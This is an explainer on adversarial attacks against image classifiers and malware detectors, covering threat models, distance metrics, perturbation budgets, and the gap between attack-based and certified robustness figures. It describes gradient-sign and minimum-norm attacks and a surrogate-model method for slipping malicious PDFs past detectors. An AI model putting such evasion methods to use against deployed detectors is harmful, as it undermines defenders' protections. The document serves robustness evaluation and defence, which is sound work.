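# Comparing adversarial attacks under matched distance metrics, and what the comparison means for claims of robustness

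## Adversarial examples and what a claim of robustness says

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is called a perturbation, and a procedure that searches for such perturbations is an attack. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the changes can be too small for a person to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the robustness of a network as a measure of how easy it is to find adversarial examples close to the original input. How easy this is depends on who is searching and which attack they use, and "close" depends on how distance is measured, so a claim that a model is robust is vague unless it specifies these conditions.

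### A classifier and a small change that fools it

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, x, and returns a label. A grey-scale image of h × w pixels is a list of hw numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network's layers turn x into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, Z(x), and they can take any value. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

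F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

F(x)ᵢ is usually interpreted as the probability, or confidence, that the model gives to class i, and the label C(x) is the class with the highest value. If two classes have logits 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. If a change to the image raises the second logit to 3, the probabilities become about 0.27 and 0.73 and the label flips. An attacker only needs to raise the logit of a wrong class above that of the correct class.

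The best-known illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a network for labelling photographs, gave one photograph the label "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed the gradient of the network's loss J (its error score on the right label y) with respect to each pixel value, kept only the sign, and moved every value by .007 in the direction that raised the loss:

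x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), with ε = .007

GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person because .007 corresponds here to the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by εmn. With 100,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by 7, although each input moves by only 0.007. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

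In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper whose online copy dates from 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found inputs that fool deep image classifiers and named them adversarial examples. Deliberate evasion of simpler classifiers is older. NIST, the US standards institute, traces it to work from 1988 and, for spam filters, from 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025).

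Random noise does far less damage than a computed perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten MNIST digits, whose pixels range from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Perturbations computed for a specific classifier reduced its accuracy to zero with a root mean square change of about 0.06 per pixel.

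That difference is why safety evaluators want results from attacks as well as from ordinary testing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an adversary searches for the failure deliberately. Developers therefore offer robustness results as evidence of how a system will behave when someone is trying to make it fail. This now matters well beyond image labels, because developers of generative models add technical protections against misuse, which NIST describes as a further target for high-stakes attacks. NIST also records that the field has a history of publishing defences after testing them against weak adversaries, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences. Anyone who relies on a robustness figure therefore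 needs to know what the testers allowed the attacker to do.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues count it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The claim is trivially false if the attacker may change anything, for example, because the attacker could then replace the panda photograph with one of a gibbon.

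An attacker may aim for one chosen wrong label (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Szegedy and colleagues ran a targeted attack that made a network label a series of pictures "ostrich". The panda attack was untargeted. It only increased the loss on the correct label, and the new label happened to be "gibbon". Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is easier to reach. Targeted attacks also differ in how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report three cases: a wrong label drawn at random, the wrong label that is easiest to reach, and the one that is hardest.

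A white-box attacker can use the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only labels. NIST calls the range between the two gray-box. Researchers who test defences mostly assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. Biggio and colleagues had already found that secrecy gave little protection. In one of their scenarios, the attacker had neither the PDF detector nor its training data. The attacker collected 100 files, used the detector to label them, trained a copy on those labels and attacked the copy. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge.

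The last part of the threat model is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The three common distances for measuring it are the number of changed coordinates (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2) and the largest change to any one coordinate (L-infinity). The panda's .007 is an L-infinity budget. Outside images, the limits can be quite different. Deleting an object from a PDF without corrupting the file is hard, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let their attacker only add keywords and measured the perturbation by the number added. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time.

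### Two kinds of search and two kinds of score

A fixed-budget attack searches for a misclassification within a given distance ε. Biggio and colleagues capped the distance and, within that cap, drove the detector's score for "malicious" as low as they could. They continued past the decision boundary because a defender could undo a bare crossing by shifting the threshold slightly. In their digit demonstration, where an altered "3" was meant to pass for a "7", the cap was a total change of 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels, or an average of about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel.

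A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for neural networks, so the attack returns a perturbation that produces the label l but may not be the smallest.

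The first kind of search gives a yes or no for each input, and the second, a minimum-norm attack, gives a distance. Either result can be used to calculate robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, for a stated distance metric and ε. With a minimum-norm attack, the inputs that count as robust are those that the model classified correctly before the attack and whose smallest known adversarial perturbation is larger than ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluations on this count.

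Many papers instead give the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works. Subtracting this rate from 100% often doesn't give the robust accuracy, because the two often have different denominators. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack flips 300 of those 900. The success rate is 300/900, or 33%, but the robust accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%, not 67%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on whether an input the model already got wrong can count as an adversarial example. If an attack doesn't limit the size of its perturbations, a success rate of 100% is almost uninformative, and they recommend reporting the size of the perturbations for such attacks.

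Two models can have the same average perturbation size but differ in robustness at a given ε. Suppose that four inputs on one model each need a perturbation of length 1 to be misclassified, while on another model three inputs need 0.1 and the fourth needs 3.7. The average is 1 for both models, but when perturbations are limited to ε = 0.5, the first model still classifies all four inputs correctly and the second classifies only one correctly.

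### A complete claim, and what each part does

Written out in full, a claim of robustness runs roughly as follows:

> On this test set, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the model classifies A% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy is X% against white-box, untargeted changes of at most ε in distance d, as measured with the following attacks and settings.

In an early example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits together with adversarial versions of them, a method known as adversarial training. A network of the same kind without this training misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples produced at ε = .25 by the one-step method used for the panda picture. The adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of such examples and about 0.8% of unchanged digits. Its accuracy was therefore 82.1% against white-box, untargeted changes of at most .25 in L-infinity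 distance, measured with a single-step attack.

Without its last clause, the sentence becomes a claim about every change of that size, which the experiment did not support. Carlini and colleagues point out that the one-step method was never meant as a strong test. In the 2014 results, adversarial examples made on the original network, without using the adversarially trained network's gradients, fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time. A white-box attacker can use those examples too, so the accuracy under the stated threat model was at most 80.4%, and a better attack could only lower it. As Scionis and colleagues put it, high robust accuracy can mean a strong defence or a weak attack. A reader cannot tell which from the figure alone. The attack's settings matter for the same reason, above all the query budget, which is the number of forward and backward passes through the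 model that the attack may use.

A model's accuracy under attack can range from near 100% to zero depending on what the attacker knows about it. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations for a simple linear classifier and tested a small neural network on the altered digits. The network got 2% of them wrong. When they computed perturbations of about the same average size for the network itself, it got all of them wrong. Someone who reported only the first test could truthfully have claimed "98% accuracy under adversarial perturbation".

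Leaving out the attacker's goal also weakens a claim of robustness, though less severely. A model may resist attacks that must produce a randomly chosen wrong label but be much less robust when any wrong label will do. This is particularly true on ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the panda example, because many of its thousand classes are similar. In malware detection, the direction of the error matters more than the number of labels, since a defender may care only about malicious files that pass as benign.

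A claim of robustness should include accuracy without an attack, because a classifier can be robust without being accurate. A classifier that answers "3" to every digit never changes its answer under any perturbation, so on ten equally common digits it scores 10% both before and after the attack. Real defences lose less accuracy than this, but NIST describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. The claim must also specify the test set, because even a proof that no adversarial example exists within ε normally covers only the particular inputs checked, as Carlini and colleagues observe.

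A value of ε means little without the dataset and the pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used .007 for the panda, .25 for MNIST, and .1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures whose pixel values they rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The MNIST value is a quarter of the full range from black to white, which would be a very large change to most photographs. They justified it by arguing that each MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily.

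A claim of robustness also depends on the distance metric. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence whose developers claim robustness to L2 perturbations of length up to 1.5. An attacker who fools it with changes below 0.1 in L-infinity distance has learned something useful about the system but has not refuted the claim, which was about L2 distance. If the claim didn't specify L2, the bound of 1.5 would be ambiguous. As an L0 bound, it would allow the attacker to change only one pixel, but as an L-infinity bound, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, it would allow the attacker to replace the whole image with any other.

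## The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances

All three distances reduce the list of differences between the changed image and the original to a single number. They do this in different ways, so an attacker makes different changes under each, and a budget in one distance has no exact equivalent in another.

### Formulas and a small example

Let r = x′ − x be the perturbation, with coordinates r₁ to rₙ. The distances are:

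L0 = the number of coordinates where rᵢ ≠ 0

L2 = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

L-infinity = max(|r₁|, |r₂|, …, |rₙ|)

If an attacker changes an image of four grey pixels from (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two pixels changed, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change, 0.4.

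Carlini and Wagner present all three as members of one family, the p-norms:

‖r‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the formula gives the L2 distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit only that change counts, which gives L-infinity. With p = 1, the formula gives the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.7 in the example. L0 fits the family only loosely, because the exponent 1/p is undefined at p = 0. It is also not a true norm, because halving every change halves the other distances but leaves L0 unchanged.

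Two other perturbations of the same four-pixel image have the same L2 distance as the first and differ from it in everything else:

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

### What an attacker may change under each budget

Under an L0 budget of t, the attacker can change up to t pixels to any values in the allowed range, so a black pixel may become white. All other pixels must stay the same. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the images within reach as a union of flat pieces, one for each possible choice of t pixels. For an image with three greyscale pixels and t = 2, there are three pieces, each a plane. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024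 pixels, so with t = 10 there are about 3 × 10²³ pieces, and no attacker can search them one by one.

This set is also not convex, meaning that the average of two permitted images may not be permitted. An attacker limited to one pixel can change the top left pixel or the bottom right one, but the average of those two images has both pixels changed. The L1, L2 and L-infinity balls (the sets of perturbations within a given distance) are all convex. This matters for software for proving robustness, because the methods that scale to larger networks mostly work on convex sets. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the smallest convex set around an L0 ball is the overlap of the pixel range with something close to an L1 ball, in which each change counts as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If values run from −1 to 1, a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 counts as 0.4 divided by 1.7,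 or about 0.235.

L1 is the usual convex substitute for L0, although an attacker with an L1 budget may also make small changes to many pixels. Scionis and colleagues group L0 and L1 as distances for sparse changes, and L2 and L-infinity as distances for dense ones. Biggio and colleagues used an L1 budget when they limited the total change to each digit to 5,000 grey levels.

An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the attacker chooses how to distribute those changes across the image. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to one value, 0.05 to each of 100 values, or about 0.009 to each of the 3,072 values. Because the changes are squared, doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to the sum.

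Under an L-infinity budget, an attack may change every value in the image by up to ε. The result is typically a faint change across the whole image, like the one in the panda example.

The best attack on a linear score depends on which distance is limited. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights wᵢ, and ignore the edges of the pixel range at first. Under L-infinity, the best attack is the sign-based change from the panda example, which raises the score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Under L2, the best attack changes each value in proportion to its weight and raises the score by ε · √(Σwᵢ²). Under L0, only the edges of the range limit the size of each change, so they can't be ignored. For a grey-scale image, the attacker calculates how much the score would rise if each pixel moved to the better end of its range, then changes the t pixels with the largest gains. Shapira and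 Drachsler-Cohen show that the sum of these t gains is the exact maximum over the L0 ball. A pixel with a large weight may be a poor choice if it is already nearly white and would need to get whiter.

### How the distances limit one another

The distances are linked by inequalities that take a line each to derive. The squared L2 distance is a sum of squares, one of which is the square of the largest change. The sum can't be smaller than that one term, so

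L-infinity ≤ L2.

The two are equal when only one coordinate changes. In the other direction, none of the n squares is larger than the square of the largest change, so their sum is at most n times that square. Taking the root gives

L2 ≤ √n × L-infinity,

with equality when every coordinate changes by the same amount. If only k coordinates change, the remaining terms are zero and the bound tightens to

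L2 ≤ √k × L-infinity.

In the four-pixel example k is 2, and 0.4 ≤ 0.5 ≤ √2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57. The second inequality also connects L0 to the other two distances, because k is the L0 distance. On a scale from 0 to 1 each value can change by at most 1, so changing k values gives an L2 distance of at most √k.

Two perturbations with the same L-infinity distance can differ in L2 distance by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of values in the input. This factor is large for images. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.4.

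### The standard budgets

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public ranking of robust image classifiers and fixed one budget for each distance. They took the values from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label of a picture should stay the same. For CIFAR-10 the budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The heading of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on the RobustBench website gives the dataset, "ℓ∞ = 8/255", "Untargeted" and the name of the test, AutoAttack, which is a fixed set of four attacks. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues still used the same budgets as their reference points, along with values for L1:

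| Dataset | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no agreed value | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | no agreed value | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

L0 has no established benchmark. Croce and colleagues named sparse (L0) changes as a possible addition to their ranking, and Scionis and colleagues report robustness to such changes without a reference budget.

The inequalities imply that an attack can stay within one of the CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, and far exceed the other. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is almost three and a half times the L2 budget. An attacker who uses the full L2 budget on a single value changes it by 127.5/255, about 16 times the L-infinity budget.

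The largest L-infinity ball that fits inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. Attackers can make larger changes and still satisfy both budgets if they alter fewer values. They can change up to 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255 before the L2 distance passes 0.5. The table below lists some perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image and the budgets each one satisfies.

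| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Within which budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 8/255 | L-infinity |
| Every value by 2.3/255 | 27.7 | 0.50 | 2.3/255 | L2 and L-infinity |
| 254 values by 8/255 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 8/255 | L1, L2 and L-infinity |
| One colour value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 127.5/255 | L1 and L2 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3.0 | 1.73 | 255/255 | L1 |

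The first and last rows have nearly the same L2 distance, although one is a faint change to the whole picture and the other is a single white dot.

Croce and Hein (2021) explain in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that researchers who want robustness under several distances deliberately choose the budgets so that no ball contains another, since the smaller ball would then be redundant. For L1 and L-infinity on CIFAR-10, neither ball contains the other as long as the L1 budget lies between 8/255 and 96.4, and the usual value of 12 is well inside that range.

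### Converting a guarantee from one distance to another

Converting a proof of robustness from one distance to another is safer than converting an attack result, but it can understate a model's robustness. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the votes, mainly for L2. To cover an L-infinity budget of ε, researchers use it to certify an L2 radius of ε√n, so that the L2 ball contains the whole L-infinity ball. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes the result as a lower bound on the true certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the guarantee holds. As the table above shows, an L2 ball of radius 1.74 also contains the image with the white dot, so a model that fails only on that image gets no certificate, even if it withstands every L-infinity change of up to 8/255.

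The certified accuracy of smoothed models falls quickly as ε grows. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) converts an ε of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 to an L2 radius of 0.4347 and cites a smoothed model with 62.6% certified accuracy there. For 8/255 the radius is 1.739, and the closest published result was 24% at 1.75. At 16/255 every smoothing method fell to 10%, the accuracy of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

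Converting a guarantee from L-infinity to L2 weakens it even more. If a model is proven robust to all changes up to 8/255 in L-infinity, the proof covers all L2 changes only up to the same size, about 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget.

*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) shows that a guarantee for both L1 and L-infinity implies one for every p-norm in between. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets for those two distances, Croce and Hein put the implied L2 radius at no more than 0.2188, less than half the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

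For a linear classifier, the same two guarantees imply robustness within a larger L2 radius. Its decision boundary is flat, so a boundary that misses both balls also misses every straight line segment between them. By Croce and Hein's formula, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the region formed by the balls and these segments has a radius of about 0.61, which covers the standard budget. Neural networks are at best piecewise linear, so Croce and Hein offer this larger radius only as a rule of thumb. Experiments are needed to determine how far robustness under one distance carries over to another in trained networks, and a later section discusses them.

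### Units and counting conventions

The same distance value can mean different things in two papers. The simplest cause is a difference in pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner use a range from 0 to 1, so switching one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off changes its value by 1.0. On a range from 0 to 255, the same switch changes it by 255. L1, L2 and L-infinity distances are all 255 times larger on the second scale, so an L2 budget of 0.5 becomes 127.5. L0 stays the same because it is a count.

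Other scales are less obvious. On a range from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about .004, so the panda's .007 would be nearly two levels. It was only one level because GoogLeNet converted pixel values to a wider range. Many models also rescale their inputs, and Croce and colleagues list custom input normalisation among the small differences that make it slow to get published models running in one framework. If a tester applies ε after the rescaling instead of before it, the attack runs at a different budget from the one in the report.

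The L0 distance between two colour images can count changed pixels or changed colour values, of which each pixel has three. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its colours changes. They consider it meaningless to let an attacker alter one colour of a pixel but not the others. An earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues, counts each colour separately, so a pixel with all three colours changed adds 3 to the distance. To compare the two attacks fairly, Carlini and Wagner ran the evaluation under both counts.

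Whether an L0 budget counts pixels or colour values can change its size by up to a factor of three. A budget of 120 covers about 12% of a CIFAR-10 image if it counts pixels and about 4% if it counts colour values. An attack that changes at most 120 colour values also changes at most 120 pixels, but one that changes 120 pixels can change up to 360 colour values. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen count by pixel and extend the idea to text, where each word counts as one item, however many numbers the model uses to represent it.

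Some papers sum the squared changes before taking the root, and others average them. Averaging gives the root mean square, which equals the L2 distance divided by √n, where n is the number of input values. Carlini and Wagner call L2 the "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula sums the squares without averaging them. Szegedy and colleagues needed a root mean square of about 0.06 to defeat a classifier of MNIST digits. These images have 784 pixels and √784 is 28, so that corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.7. On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is a root mean square of only 0.009. Squaring causes similar confusion. Attacks often minimise the squared L2 distance because it is easier to optimise, and an L2 distance of 0.5 becomes 0.25 when squared.

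Even when the formula and scale are fixed, the meaning of an L2 budget depends on image size. Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so √n is about 518. The ImageNet budget of 3.0 is six times the CIFAR-10 budget, but if an attacker spreads each budget evenly over an image, each value changes by only about 1.5/255 on ImageNet, compared with 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10.

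To keep the change per value constant, the L2 budget must grow in proportion to √n. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) does this in an experiment with L2 radii of 0.435, 0.6525 and 0.87, which correspond to a change of 2/255 per value on square colour images 32, 48 and 64 pixels wide.

An L-infinity limit doesn't depend on image size, since it applies to each value separately. Croce and colleagues used this property in their ImageNet ranking, where the models shrink or crop pictures to different sizes but are all tested at the same limit of 4/255. L0 is as sensitive to size as L2 is. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack had to change ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST. The higher count doesn't by itself show greater robustness, because the ImageNet pictures have 114 times as many pixels, so the share that had to change was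 about eleven times smaller.

**Rounding.** Attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous numbers, but image files store whole levels from 0 to 255. Saving an adversarial image therefore moves each value by up to half a level. On CIFAR-10, these changes can add up to an L2 distance of 0.11, more than a fifth of the standard budget. A perturbation of 0.4 levels on every value has an L2 distance of about 0.09 and disappears on rounding, so a minimum-norm attack that ignores rounding can be counted as successful even though its adversarial image can't be stored in the file.

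Rounding pixel values to whole levels hardly matters when the changes are large. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects the one-step sign attack at ε = 0.1, and most earlier work had ignored it. JSMA was an exception because it sets the pixels it changes to 0 or 255. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks find much smaller perturbations, so they round every result before counting it as a success. If a rounded image no longer fools the model, they adjust one pixel value at a time until it does. This search never failed in their tests.

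## What follows when an attack fails

Suppose a tester has fixed the distance, the pixel scale and the budget ε, runs an attack on a correctly classified image and finds nothing. The tester then counts the model as robust on that image. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The attack found no misclassified image within ε of the original.
2. If there had been one, the attack would have found it.
3. So there is none, and the model is robust on this image at ε.

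The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Anyone can check the first by running the attack again. The second is much harder because it concerns what the attack would have done if this model had been vulnerable. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) rephrase the second premise as a question for testers: would the evaluation detect adversarial examples if the model had any? They consider this easier to reason about in advance than whether such examples exist.

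A successful attack, even a crude or lucky one, is enough to show that a model is not robust on an input, because the tester can measure the altered image's distance from the original and see the wrong label. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) makes the same point about heuristic attacks, which are not guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example. If such an attack succeeds within ε, the model is certainly not robust on that input, but if it fails, the model may or may not be robust.

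*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) lists several reasons an attack can miss adversarial examples: poorly chosen settings, too few steps and gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable error in applying them.

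There is probably no fast attack that always finds an adversarial example when one exists. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε of an input is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is a worst-case result, and attacks may still do well on the networks that people train in practice.

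### Upper and lower bounds

For a given image, let d* be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. An attack that succeeds at distance u shows that d* is at most u. A proof that no adversarial example exists within distance l shows that d* is greater than l. If an attack succeeds at 12/255 and a proof covers 5/255, the model's robustness at 8/255 is unknown. Carlini and Wagner warn that the upper bound may be useless if the attacks are weak.

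The same bounds apply to a whole test set:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy counts only images that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. If the proofs are correct, accuracy under an attack limited to ε cannot be lower than certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this to check its own proofs, and accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than certified accuracy at every budget tested.

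One way to obtain such a proof is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculates the range of each layer's outputs in turn. The final ranges contain every score the network can produce within the budget. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is higher than the highest score in every other class's range, no attack within the budget can succeed.

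The ranges usually contain scores that the network can't produce. Suppose a network copies one pixel into two values, a and b, and the correct class leads by a − b + 0.1. Because a and b are always equal, the lead is always 0.1. But if the pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent and puts the lead between −0.1 and 0.3. The proof fails although the network is robust, so a failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack. Complete verifiers avoid this problem by calculating exact bounds, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially.

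Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. They trained a "teacher" on adversarial examples. They then trained a "student" to match the teacher's outputs even on attacked images, while also keeping the student's interval bounds tight. The results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity were:

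| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one percentage point, while the teacher's could be almost anything up to 41.99%. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. This doesn't mean that an attacker could fool the teacher on every image. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes adversarially trained networks in general as far more resistant to attack than ordinary ones, but notes that they lack guarantees and may be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

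Tightening the student's bounds lowered its accuracy on unmodified images by almost 20 points. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for this budget is 40.39%, for SortNet, a network with a specialised architecture. Either SortNet or the teacher could be more robust, because SortNet's figure is a minimum for its robust accuracy and the teacher's, 41.99%, is a maximum.

### How close attacks come to the true minimum

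On very small networks, a complete verifier can calculate d* to any chosen precision, so researchers can measure how far an attack falls short. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this with a verifier called Reluplex. Given an image and a distance, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance or returns one.

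For each image, the researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and used the distance it found as the upper bound, with zero as the lower bound. They then used Reluplex to test distances in between, raising the lower bound when it proved that no adversarial example existed within the tested distance and reducing the upper bound when it found one. They stopped when the two bounds were less than 0.001 apart.

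They used ten MNIST digits and all nine wrong labels for each, or 90 targeted attacks per setting. The network had 24 hidden neurons in each layer and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of digits correctly. They also tested an adversarially trained version. Many searches ran out of time, and the distances below are averages over those that finished:

| Network | Distance | Searches finished | Attack | True minimum | Average gap |
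|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini, Katz and colleagues disregard the L1 result for the standard network because only six searches finished. They conclude from the other results that iterative attacks come close to the minimum distance, but some individual attacks found distances well above it. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum L-infinity distance was 21% to 47% smaller than the one the attack found.

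In these cases, the attack had moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step could improve on. It reached the true minimum if the researchers first moved the image slightly in the right direction, but random moves didn't help much. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others on the same image. Repeating an attack with new targets therefore adds less assurance than the same number of independent tests would.

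The exact distances also make it possible to compare the two networks without relying on any attack. Across the 35 L-infinity searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, although the minimum fell in seven cases. Carlini and Wagner's attack alone would have given a factor of about 4.3.

Marro and Lombardi later made a larger comparison under L-infinity, with about 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on each image, one of which only added random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example. On average, its distance was 4.09% above the exact minimum on MNIST and 2.21% above on CIFAR-10. With an error of 4%, a test at ε = 0.1 would wrongly count an input as robust only if its true minimum were between about 0.096 and 0.1.

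These results support the second premise for small networks with ordinary or adversarial training. They probably make attacks look somewhat better than they are, because Marro and Lombardi left out the cases the exact solver couldn't finish (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10). The networks were also weak classifiers by current standards. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 networks labelled only 48% to 56% of images correctly. Even with such small networks, the experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours, so the method is impractical for networks of normal size.

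Attacks can overestimate the smallest adversarial perturbation by much more on larger networks. Brendel and colleagues tested a larger adversarially trained MNIST network under L2. Carlini and Wagner's attack found a median distance of 3.24, even though Brendel and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings for it. Their own attack found 1.15, so 3.24 is at least 2.8 times the true median.

### How a weak attack can reverse a ranking

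A tester might hope that a weak attack at least ranks defences correctly, since it makes all of them look better than they are. That holds only if it overstates their robustness by similar amounts. In the following example, the tester uses the same attack, distance and budget for two defences:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 90% | 90% |
| True robust accuracy | 30% | 40% |
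| Correctly classified but vulnerable | 60% | 50% |
| Share of vulnerable inputs that the attack finds | 60% | 90% |
| Inputs that the attack flips | 36% | 45% |
| Vulnerable inputs that the attack misses | 24% | 5% |
| Reported robust accuracy | 54% | 45% |

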